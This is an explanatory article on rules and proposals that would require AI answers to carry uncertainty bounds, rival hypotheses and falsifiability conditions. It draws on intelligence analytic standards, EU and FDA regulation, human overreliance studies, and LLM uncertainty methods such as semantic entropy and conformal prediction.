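# Requiring uncertainty bounds, competing hypotheses and falsifiability conditions in AI outputs

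## What do the requirements ask for, and what mistake are they meant to prevent?

Requirements for qualified output are existing or proposed rules that require an artificial intelligence (AI) system to state how uncertain its answer is, which other explanations remain possible, and what observation would show the answer to be wrong. Some proposals cover chatbots that anyone can use, most of which run on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it). Others cover decision-support software, which gives a recommendation to a doctor, an intelligence analyst or a military officer, who then decides. All of them aim to keep people from treating an AI answer as a settled conclusion.

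The idea has come up in several fields. *What if AI knew when to say I don't know*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association for computer security, uses intelligence tradecraft as its model and calls for systems to set out competing hypotheses "and what would discriminate between them". In medicine, *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) argues for tools that help doctors plan for several probable outcomes instead of one.

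### One answer in two forms

Suppose that a company's website goes down at night and the engineer on duty asks an AI system why. The bare form of the answer is one sentence: "An attack caused the outage." The qualified form, with figures invented for illustration, runs like this:

> The cause was an attack (43% likely), a configuration error (36%) or a hardware fault (21%). Repair should take 4 hours, with a 90% interval of 2 to 11 hours. If the change log shows that an authorised update switched the service off at the minute it failed, that would rule out an attack.

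Both forms can come from the same ranking, with the attack as the most likely explanation. But the engineer who reads only the first form cannot tell that, by the system's own figures, the attack explanation is more likely false (57%) than true.

A statement that limits an answer in this way is a *qualifier*, and the example contains three kinds. An *uncertainty bound* is a probability, a probability distribution or an interval that indicates how far the answer may be from the truth. The 43% and the range of 2 to 11 hours are both uncertainty bounds.

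*Competing hypotheses* are two or more explanations or answers that cannot all be true, together with the support for each. A split such as 43/36/21 assumes that the list of hypotheses is complete, because the percentages add up to 100 and leave no room for another cause. If a builder cut a cable outside the engineer's office, all three hypotheses are wrong, but the figures don't show it. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) describes the same problem in classifiers, programs that sort inputs into fixed categories. A classifier that reads handwritten zip codes must spread its scores over the ten digits even when the mark is a squashed bug.

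A *falsifiability condition* is a stated observation that would show the answer wrong or force a stated revision of it. The change-log entry is a condition of the first kind. One of the second, weaker kind might lower the probability of an attack to 10% if the firewall recorded no unusual traffic in the hour before the failure. In *Falsifier-Driven AI Decisions*, the pseudonymous blogger hexisteme (2026) would accept no AI claim without such conditions. Borrowing from the philosopher Karl Popper, hexisteme argues that a claim nothing could refute is a story, not a prediction. One blogger is weak authority for a rule, but the reasoning explains why a percentage alone might not be enough. Given only "43%", the engineer has reason to doubt the answer but doesn't know what to do next. The list adds two other places to look, and the log entry is something to check first.

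### What a range means, and where the doubt comes from

"A 90% interval" can mean at least three different things. One is a *confidence interval*, which estimates a fixed quantity, such as the average repair time for outages of this type. The percentage describes the method, not any single interval, which either contains the true value or does not. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that if someone repeatedly computes 95% intervals, with valid assumptions each time, on average 95% of them will contain the true value.

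Most readers instead want a 90% probability that the truth lies inside this particular range. A *credible interval* supports that reading, but it requires a prior distribution, which is an assumption about how plausible each value was before the data came in. *Six textbook mistakes in data analysis* (2022) points out a second drawback, which is that over many datasets, credible intervals will not in general contain the true value at their stated rate. Statisticians still dispute how much anyone may say about a single confidence interval. *Confidence as Forecast* (2026) defends a middle position, that a person may forecast with 95% probability that a given 95% interval contains the true value, but should change the forecast if the interval itself gives a reason to. For example, an interval from minus infinity to infinity certainly contains the true value.

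Instead of either of these, the engineer needs a *prediction interval*, a range for one future observation, because tonight's repair is a single event. This range is usually much wider. If 100 past repairs averaged 6 hours with a standard deviation of 2, and repair times follow a bell curve, the 90% confidence interval for the average runs from about 5.7 to 6.3 hours, while the 90% prediction interval for the next repair runs from about 2.7 to 9.3. With 400 past repairs, the first range shrinks by half and the second barely changes. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) stresses this difference for forecasts about individual offenders. A rule that required "a 90% interval" without naming the kind would therefore accept the range of 5.7 to 6.3 hours, although only about one repair in eight would fall inside it.

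Uncertainty also differs in its source. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more information can reduce it, while *aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the standard example of a fair coin, which a language model cannot predict with better than 50% accuracy however much data it has. In the outage, the cause is already a fact, so the 43/36/21 split reflects missing knowledge and the right log could settle it tonight. The repair time depends partly on accidents that have not happened yet. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes a similar point about military decision support, where some uncertainty about a question like "What will the enemy do?" remains after any amount of analysis. A falsifiability condition is therefore most immediately useful when the uncertainty is epistemic, since the engineer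 can often only wait to see how chance events turn out.

The boundary between chance and missing knowledge is less firm than the coin suggests. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so what had looked like chance would turn out to be missing knowledge. In *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) show that popular definitions contradict each other. In their example, a program has narrowed a yes-or-no question to two theories, one on which the outcome is always yes and one on which it is always no. Its epistemic uncertainty is as high as possible if the term means disagreement between the remaining theories, but almost zero if it means the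 number of theories left. They also cite tests in which measures of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so a rule that demanded separate figures might often get the same information twice. They suggest that a chatbot should explain why it is uncertain, which options there are and what further information would help, which comes close to the three qualifiers.

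These figures are of little use unless they match the facts over many cases. A system has good *calibration* if, for example, about 70% of the claims to which it gives 70% turn out to be true. Rudner and Toner use the example of a program that examines eye scans for retinal disease. If it is calibrated, eight in ten of the scans it rates at 80% show a diseased retina, and a doctor can sensibly treat a patient at 30% differently from one at 0.1%, even though neither is likely to have the disease. For ranges, the equivalent measure is *coverage*, the share of intervals that contain the true value. No single outage can show that 43% was the wrong figure, since the cause a calibrated system ranks first will often turn out to be wrong. A system can also be calibrated without being useful. If 43% of all outages were attacks, a system that gave 43% every time would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't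 help anyone judge whether tonight's outage was an attack.

### An answer mistaken for a finding

The requirements are meant to keep readers from taking fluent, confident text for an established result and then no longer looking for alternatives. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a shift from claims that need evaluation to judgments that people defer to.

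People have always deferred somewhat to human experts, but experts also hesitate, add conditions and sometimes admit they have no answer, which prompts listeners to weigh the advice. The psychologist Steven Shaw, in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), contrasts this with AI, which "carries few markers of doubt". Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that citations, orderly structure and an assertive tone lead people to mistake polish for reliability.

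*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, that show the second part of the mistake, ending the search. Participants answered six hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI system almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication with prewritten wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The second study also measured confidence. With no money at stake, access to AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

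Paying ten cents for a right answer and deducting ten for a wrong one helped a little. In the third study, which reminded people of the stakes before every question, those with AI declined 8% of the time instead of 2%, but people without AI declined 41% of the time. When the AI answer appeared on the screen automatically, as it does above many search results, unpaid participants declined 1% of the time. These experiments used bad advice on purpose, so they measure how people respond to wrong answers, not how often they get them. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, frequently answered most of the same questions correctly. No group saw a qualified answer, so the experiments are good evidence of the problem but provide no evidence on whether qualifying answers would help.

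In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) found a related pattern, which they called cognitive surrender, among 1,372 participants working on reasoning puzzles. Compared with people without AI, those with an AI assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong, and they were more confident in both cases.

An older result may matter more to the argument for the requirements. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well readers could separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones using its explanations, and how well the model's internal probabilities separated them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78, and readers of the ordinary explanations scored about 0.59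 to 0.60. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o) are now old, but the gap shows that a system can contain information about doubt that doesn't reach the person who needs it. A compulsory qualifier should give them that information.

Two terms from research on automation describe the danger more precisely. *Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and check it too little. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military AI, Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect it to be worst when software combines several analytical steps into one recommendation and time is short. *Overreliance*, which can result from this bias, is accepting an AI answer that is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that overreliance is a behaviour, not an attitude. A programmer who distrusts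 an AI tool but accepts its insecure code to save time has still overrelied on it.

A requirement should produce *selective reliance*, in which people accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones. A warning could fail to do this by lowering people's trust without changing their behaviour. It could also make them reject good and bad answers alike, which replaces overreliance with underreliance. That is also a failure, because in many tasks it is rational to defer to a more accurate system.

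### Five links between a qualifier and a better decision

A qualifier can do this only if five things hold in sequence:

1. The qualifier is true.
2. The person notices it.
3. The person understands it as meant.
4. It changes what the person does.
5. The decision improves.

The engineer's response could fail at any of the five links. The true chance of an attack, given the evidence, might be 15% rather than 43%. The engineer might read the word "attack" and skip the rest, or mistake the interval of 2 to 11 hours for a guarantee. Even after reading and understanding everything, the engineer might call the security team first out of habit. The engineer might also misread an entry in the change log and reject a correct explanation. If each link held four times in five, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would hold about one time in three.

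The evidence differs from link to link, partly because each needs a different kind of test. Researchers can test the first link, calibration, without users by comparing stated probabilities with known answers. Rudner and Toner report that good calibration is achievable in the laboratory but not guaranteed on data unlike the training data. Testing whether people notice and understand uncertainty requires readers, and even those with a technical education can misunderstand it. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies of students, researchers and professionals. Among American medical residents, plastic surgery residents and nursing faculty, the share of correct answers to questions about confidence intervals ranged from about 12% to 46%.

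Testing the last two links requires people who make a decision with a known right answer, and a comparison group that decides without the qualifier. Success at the earlier links doesn't show that these two hold. The military memo's example of decision support is a ranked target list with a confidence level beside each entry, yet Rosen and Anderson-Samways still count automation bias among its dangers. Steyvers and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They selected cases in which the wording of an explanation ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people were much better at judging which answers to believe, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When participants overruled the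 model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

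## Who already requires such statements, and of whom?

Intelligence agencies wrote the oldest rules of this kind for their own analysts, after finding that readers could understand a report quite differently from how its writers meant it. In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalled answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

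The phrase had misled its readers. It had also never stood for an agreed probability, so nobody could have tested it for calibration.

Kent and another board member, Max Foster, tried to fix the meanings. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, but found that the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. Their second attempt started from the numbers and had only five grades, which were "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6 points), "probable" (75%, give or take about 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). Kent kept the word "possible" off the scale and reserved it for important events to which nobody could honestly attach odds. Writers were not to put adjectives such as "serious" in front of it. A rule requiring a percentage in every AI answer would leave no place for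 that category.

Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", resisted. One said that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision. They also liked phrases such as "may well", which suggest odds where the evidence is too thin for "probably". Their best argument was that many readers are poets too and will miss a careful definition however hard the writer works at it. Kent admitted this was true and deplored it. Rank was also a problem, since no drafter could tell the director of central intelligence that a phrase just scribbled down broke the rules. The chart never became the standard glossary Kent had hoped for. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a survey from about the same time that found general agreement on "probable" and much disagreement on other expressions.

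### The American directive and the British standards

Official definitions came decades later, after a much larger failure. Congress responded to the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes with a law that made someone responsible for proper analytic methods (McMahon, 2024, *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*). This led to Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) first issued in 2007. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), has had technical amendments since.

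Its nine tradecraft standards require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain uncertainties, separate information from assumptions and judgments, analyse alternatives, address what matters to the customer, argue clearly, explain changes from earlier judgments, judge accurately, and use visual information where it helps. The three qualifiers appear in the standards on uncertainty, judgments and alternatives.

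The directive is strictest about uncertainty bounds. An analyst who expresses a likelihood must use a fixed set of terms, each tied to a range of probabilities. Britain has a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick, from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). PHIA's standards cover analysts across government. Its *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) explains that analysts use words because most intelligence judgments aren't based on quantitative data, and a bare "55%" would look too precise.

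| ODNI term | Range | PHIA term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to below 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
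| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to below 100% |

The American and British scales look alike but can describe the same probabilities very differently. In the website outage example, the probabilities were 43% for an attack, 36% for a configuration error and 21% for a hardware fault. On the American scale, all three are "unlikely", which is correct but hides the ranking, so an engineer who saw only the words would not know where to look first. On the British scale, the attack is a "realistic possibility" and the nearest terms for the other two are "unlikely" and "highly unlikely", which preserves the ranking.

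The Yardstick leaves gaps between its ranges, and one of them falls at 50%, so it has no term for an even chance. "Realistic possibility" also breaks Kent's rule against modifying "possible", although the Yardstick gives the phrase a numerical range. Experiments can test whether readers understand any of these terms as intended.

Both countries separate the likelihood of an event from confidence in the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can put heads at 50% with high confidence. Someone guessing how a foreign cabinet will vote might also say 50%, but with low confidence, because one new report could change the estimate a lot. To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

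PHIA grades confidence as high, moderate or low, after checking the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. A written statement then explains where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. By this standard, the usual "80% confident" from a language model is incomplete, because it doesn't show whether the number rests on good evidence or on almost none.

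The directive is clear but less exact about competing hypotheses. Analysts should "identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses", especially when uncertainty is high, the subject is complex, or an improbable event would have serious results. When they discuss an alternative, they should address factors "such as" its assumptions, likelihood or implications, so an analyst could describe a rival explanation and its consequences without saying how probable it is. In the outage, "A configuration error is also plausible and would need a different repair team" might meet the requirement, although it gives little help in deciding whether to call that team.

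Under the directive, analysts should, "as appropriate", identify indicators that would alter a judgment if detected. They should also identify indicators that would make an alternative more or less likely, this time without the qualifier "as appropriate". These requirements are close to a falsifiability condition but weaker, because an indicator only has to change the judgment, and the analyst need not say by how much or in which direction. For example, an analyst could write "Unusual firewall traffic would alter this assessment", but an engineer who found such traffic would still have to work out what the analyst would now believe.

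So ODNI's directive covers all three qualifiers in some form, but only the uncertainty bound in full. Products "shall" be consistent with the standards, but most of the detailed instructions use "should", and analysts apply them in a way that suits each product's purpose and deadline. The directive uses "must" for the probability terms and the ban on mixing likelihood with confidence. Agencies enforce the rest through yearly training and regular reviews of finished reports. The directive also discourages too much qualification. It calls for a clear main message at the start and tells analysts not to avoid a difficult judgment for fear of being wrong.

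Under the British standards in PHIA (2025), judgments "should be falsifiable", meaning they can be tested against events and are not true by definition. Each judgment should contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. Analysts should also be able to think of information or events that would contradict their hypothesis.

A timeframe makes a forecast easier to test. "The group will probably attack" can never be proved wrong, because there is always more time to wait. Adding "before June" gives readers a date to check it against, although a single miss doesn't refute a "probably". For a claim about the past, such as the cause of an outage, a timeframe adds little, and the reader needs to know what evidence to look for.

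PHIA requires analysts to be *able* to conceive of contrary evidence, which they can do without writing it down. They should evaluate differing hypotheses systematically, but record this work for the audit trail. The report itself should include contradictory information where it significantly affects a judgment. An assessment could therefore follow the British rules closely and still show a minister one explanation, with a probability word and a confidence rating. This would be reasonable if the rules were meant to make analysts think better, but it would do less to keep the minister from taking the answer as settled.

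These standards apply to everyone in the British government's intelligence analysis profession who does all-source assessment, according to PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*. In the United States, the Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that the Senate intelligence committee reported in May, would give the analytic standards the force of statute and change many of the directive's "shoulds" to "shalls". Any all-source report would have to assess alternative hypotheses and name the indicators that would affect their likelihood. Indicators that would change the main judgment would still be required only "as appropriate".

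Most reports would also need a section explaining how they met the standards on sources, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives and changes of view. The bill exempts reports of under 300 words and anything produced for the President's Daily Brief from that section. The standards would still apply to the brief, but the President would not get the explanation. The House intelligence committee passed its own version of the annual bill in July, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026).

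### When software does part of the analysis

All these rules apply to finished reports. An AI system's answer to an analyst is material for a report, so a tool could answer "An attack caused the outage" with no qualifier and nobody would have broken Directive 203. The analyst must meet the standards when writing up the result. If an agency published an assessment that a machine had drafted, the standards would apply in full, because they cover every analytic product, however it was made.

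To state a likelihood and explain its basis, an analyst needs to know how strong the evidence is and what else might explain it. If a tool leaves this out, the analyst has to redo the work or invent the qualifier. McMahon, a government intelligence analyst who wrote the paper as a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, asked what a generative AI tool would have to do before its user could meet Directive 203. The paper sets out criteria for a future experiment and covers two of the directive's nine standards. It contains no test results, though it is sometimes taken for a test of AI against the directive.

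One requirement is to separate information, assumptions and judgments. In McMahon's example, a surveillance team reports that a suspected spy drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and then pulled over. A tool that reduces this to "the suspect drove evasively" has replaced the facts with an interpretation. To pass, it would have to give the facts with citations, mark the interpretation as its own, and cite a source that describes such driving as a way to evade surveillance. If a later report showed that somebody else was driving, the tool would have to revise its conclusion.

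The other standard, analysis of alternatives, requires the tool to offer a plausible rival explanation, state the assumptions behind it, and explain why it was less persuasive than the main judgment. This is close to the definition of competing hypotheses, although it doesn't require a probability for each hypothesis.

The criteria leave out the other two qualifiers. McMahon didn't choose the standard on uncertainty, and set aside the indicators in both of the chosen standards to keep the test simple. In the surveillance example, the tool must revise its conclusion when a second report shows that the driver was someone else, but it need not have told the analyst beforehand that the driver's identity was worth checking. An analyst who never receives the second report would not benefit from the tool's ability to revise.

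McMahon's proposed amendment to Directive 203 puts the duty on people. It would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their own judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The paper cites studies in which knowledge workers let an AI tool's judgment replace their own. These studies are a good reason to worry, but also a reason to doubt the remedy, since an instruction to think independently may do little for people who believe they already do. The paper also recommends better tools, following principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology under which a system gives reasons for its output and operates only when it is confident enough. Withholding doubtful answers can prevent some errors, but users still don't learn how uncertain the remaining answers are.

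Seven months later, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as Directive 505, gave the intelligence agencies their own AI rules. It comes closer than any other American intelligence rule to setting a requirement for the software itself. Agencies must, "when relevant", design and deploy AI so that their staff can follow analytic standards, including Directive 203. Staff must be able to review, challenge and reject AI recommendations, and they remain responsible for the analysis. Agencies should tell recipients of data if AI produced or substantially influenced it, for example with a watermark, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent this.

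A watermark shows where a statement came from, not how likely it is to be true, so it isn't a qualifier. The design rule is more promising, because a tool that hides the uncertainty in its output arguably breaks the rule by preventing an analyst from explaining that uncertainty. But an agency could reply that links to the source documents are enough, because the analyst can read them and form a judgment. The directive doesn't settle the matter. It also exempts AI that is free to the public from nearly all its provisions when staff use it unmodified and on public terms, so it mostly wouldn't cover an analyst's use of an ordinary free chatbot.

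Directive 505 was meant to advance a national security memorandum from the Biden administration, and its minimum risk practices came from that memorandum. In June 2026 the Trump administration rescinded the memorandum and replaced it. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the replacement as putting speed of adoption ahead of governance. The change weakens the framework around the directive's duty on analytic standards but doesn't by itself cancel that duty. The paragraph on analytic standards doesn't depend on the old memorandum, and the directive takes its legal authority from statutes and an older executive order.

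Newer proposals mostly concern the record of what AI did. Some people in the intelligence community want analysts to separate AI contributions from human ones, describe the prompts they used, compare several models, and keep logs so that reviewers can trace a bad judgment to its source. They also want to strengthen devil's advocacy and other methods that make people challenge a conclusion. The U.S. Senate bill would order a study of whether agencies should identify intelligence that AI generated or materially changed, and it has a section on the "clear labeling" of AI outputs used to select targets. These measures could help people find errors afterwards, but none of the proposals for analysts would require a model to attach a probability, a rival explanation or a disconfirming observation to its answer.

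### Law and the developers' own rules

Outside intelligence work, the broadest law is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Articles 13 to 15 apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and some software for hiring, education and policing. Article 13 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to supply instructions stating how accurate it is, by what measure, and which known circumstances could reduce that accuracy. The organisation using the system must also be able to interpret its output. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that human overseers can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or ignore its output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must also declare in the instructions.

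These are facts about the system as a whole. A diagnostic tool's manual could give its accuracy as 94% while the tool shows doctors only a diagnosis. That figure is an average over many patients, so it doesn't distinguish an easy case from one the tool nearly got wrong. A regulator might argue that nobody can interpret an output properly without some indication of its uncertainty, but the articles don't expressly require one for each output. They also don't mention competing hypotheses or falsifiability conditions.

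The Act originally set most duties for high-risk systems to start in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to start in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a provider's deadline depends on that amendment. General-purpose chatbots are not high-risk merely because the public uses them. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover most intelligence analysis.

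Under the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 US law, some medical decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that such software explain its logic and limitations and flag missing or unusual patient data. The FDA also favoured a list of options over a single instruction, a modest push towards competing hypotheses. But it treated a risk score for a specific disease as a feature of a regulated device, so adding a probability could subject a developer to more regulation. The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026 and eased its position on software that gives a single recommendation.

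For AI that does count as a device, FDA draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that manufacturers describe limitations and report performance with confidence intervals. These intervals describe average performance, so they have the same weakness as the accuracy figure in a European manual. FDA guidance is not legally binding on manufacturers.

Of the documents covered here, only those from AI companies deal directly with how a chatbot words its answers. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, tell the model to express uncertainty when this would or should affect what the user does, and to take more care when a mistake would have serious consequences. They rank a confident right answer above a hedged right one, and a confident wrong answer last, below both a hedged wrong answer and no answer. Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document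 for its Claude models, makes calibration part of honesty. The January 2026 version tells Claude to acknowledge uncertainty when relevant and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has.

OpenAI's ranking places a hedged right answer below an unhedged one, which is one reason a developer might not want a qualifier on everything. Neither document prescribes a fixed scale like the intelligence agencies' tables, or makes rival explanations and falsifiability conditions a standard part of an answer. Both are also statements of intent, which a company can rewrite when it likes, and training models towards them doesn't guarantee that the models comply.

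| Rule or proposal | Who must comply | Qualifiers | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent's chart | Writers of intelligence estimates | Uncertainty bound, in words | No, never adopted |
| ODNI, Directive 203 | US intelligence agencies and analysts | Uncertainty bound; alternatives; indicators, partly "as appropriate" | Yes, within the agencies |
| PHIA standards and Yardstick | UK government intelligence analysts | All three, though alternatives may stay in the audit trail and contrary evidence in the analyst's head | Yes, within the profession |
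| U.S. Senate bill, section 603 | US intelligence agencies | As Directive 203, with firmer wording | Only if enacted |
| McMahon's amendment | Analysts who use generative AI | Confidence in their own judgments | No, a proposal |
| ODNI, Directive 505 | US intelligence agencies, in designing and deploying AI | None in the output itself; staff must be able to meet Directive 203 | Yes, within the agencies |
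| EU AI Act, Articles 13–15 | Providers of high-risk systems | None for each answer; accuracy of the system as a whole | Yes, once the duties apply |
| FDA guidance | Makers of medical software | None required for each answer; limitations and average performance | No, recommendations |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI's models, through training | Expressions of uncertainty, when they matter to the user | No, company policy |
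| Anthropic's constitution | Claude models, through training | Calibrated expressions of uncertainty, when relevant | No, company policy |

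## Can an AI model state its own uncertainty correctly?

Developers can get a language model's uncertainty figure from four main sources: the probabilities the model computes as it writes, the percentage it states when asked, how often its answers agree when the question is repeated, and its record of errors on past cases. These measure different things, so the first three could give 97%, 80% and 60% for the same answer even if all the arithmetic is correct.

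### Probabilities, statements and repeated answers

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability that the model would write exactly that text. This takes almost no extra computation, since the model already computes the token probabilities as it writes.

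A language model assigns probabilities to wordings, not to claims. Rudner and Toner note that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are all correct answers to one question, but each requires different predictions about the next word. Suppose a model would write the short form 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 30% and the full sentence 15%. No wording gets more than 50%, yet the model would name Paris 95% of the time. Conversely, a false statement may get a very high probability because many documents repeat it in the same words. Even the 95% describes what the model would write, not how often such answers are true. Rudner and Toner add that training penalises confident errors to some extent, but that this does not necessarily produce calibrated probabilities.

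Outsiders often can't see a model's token probabilities. Many recent systems are *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) report in *SELFDOUBT* that the commercial services offering these models do not reveal the token probabilities for those steps.

*Verbalised confidence* is a confidence level that the model writes out in words or numbers. Anyone who can use a chatbot can ask how sure it is, and one answer is enough. But the stated confidence is generated text, like the rest of the model's output. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that training teaches a model how people express confidence, but not how often statements made with that confidence are correct. Nothing in the method ensures that answers given with "80%" confidence are right 80% of the time, so only a test can show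 whether they are.

A developer can also ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If seven out of ten answers give an attack as the cause of an outage, the agreement is 70%. Because differently worded answers can mean the same thing, a second program has to group them by meaning. *Semantic entropy* measures how scattered the answers are across these groups. It is the sum of −p × ln(p) over the groups, where p is each group's share of the answers, so it is zero if all ten answers mean the same thing and 0.61 if they split seven to three. For longer texts, *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) uses another model to check what share of the repeated responses contradict a given sentence, and subtracts that share from one.

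Grouping a model's answers by meaning keeps differences in wording from counting as disagreement, but it doesn't show whether the answers are true. A model that has learned a wrong date may repeat it ten times out of ten.

Repetition also takes more computation, which may not be worth it. Pandey and colleagues compared several methods on seven reasoning models and three sets of multiple-choice questions. Their main measure was the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy, with ten samples per question, averaged 0.74, while a single stated percentage averaged 0.75 with about a tenth of the computation. Semantic entropy did slightly better (0.90 against 0.88) on a second measure, which tests how well the scores help decide which questions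 to answer and which to leave to someone else.

They also searched the models' written reasoning for doubting words such as "maybe". When the reasoning contained none, the answer was right 96% of the time. Only a quarter of all answers passed this filter, ranging from 1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The filter is an easy way to find some answers that need less checking, but the other three quarters need another method.

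### Conformal prediction, step by step

*Conformal prediction* measures how badly the model did on cases with known answers. For questions with a fixed list of possible answers, it produces a *prediction set*, a shorter list built to contain the right answer at a chosen rate.

In the common "split" version, the developer sets aside some cases that the model did not train on. Suppose the company with the failed website has records of 99 past outages with known causes and will accept a 10% error rate.

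1. For each past outage, take the probability that the model gave to the true cause and subtract it from one. A high score means that the model gave the truth little probability.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. The rank comes from (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Say that this score is 0.82.
3. For a new outage, keep every cause with a score of at most 0.82, which means every cause with a probability of at least 0.18.

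If the model now gives 0.55 to an attack, 0.25 to a configuration error, 0.12 to a hardware fault and 0.08 to a cut cable, the set contains the attack and the configuration error.

The method relies on the new outage resembling the old ones, in the sense that any of the 100 could equally well have been the new one. The score of its true cause is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true cause. This holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong, though a poor model produces larger sets than a good one.

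The 90% describes how often the lists contain the true cause over many outages, like the percentage attached to a confidence interval. It is not the probability that tonight's cause is on the list, and the model's own figures for the two causes add up to only 80%. Coverage can also differ between kinds of outage. Suppose nine outages in ten are routine, and the lists contain the true cause for 95% of those but only 45% of the unusual ones. Overall coverage is still 90%, but an engineer facing an unusual failure would get a much less reliable list under the same "90%" label.

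The weak point is the assumption that new cases resemble past ones. If the company has since moved to a different hosting provider, its 99 old outages may be of little use in predicting the next one. Rudner and Toner warn that developers often cannot detect when the assumption fails. They add that it would fail in all their examples of applications where models are prone to error and better uncertainty estimates would be most welcome. A developer can update the records, but they won't yet include a method that an attacker has just invented.

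Free text is harder still, because Step 3 goes through every possible label and nobody can list every sentence a chatbot might write. A developer can sample a dozen answers and treat those as the list, but if all twelve are wrong, no threshold will add the right one. Separately, only trials with people can settle whether a list of two causes helps an engineer more than a single answer.

### Uncertainty in the weights

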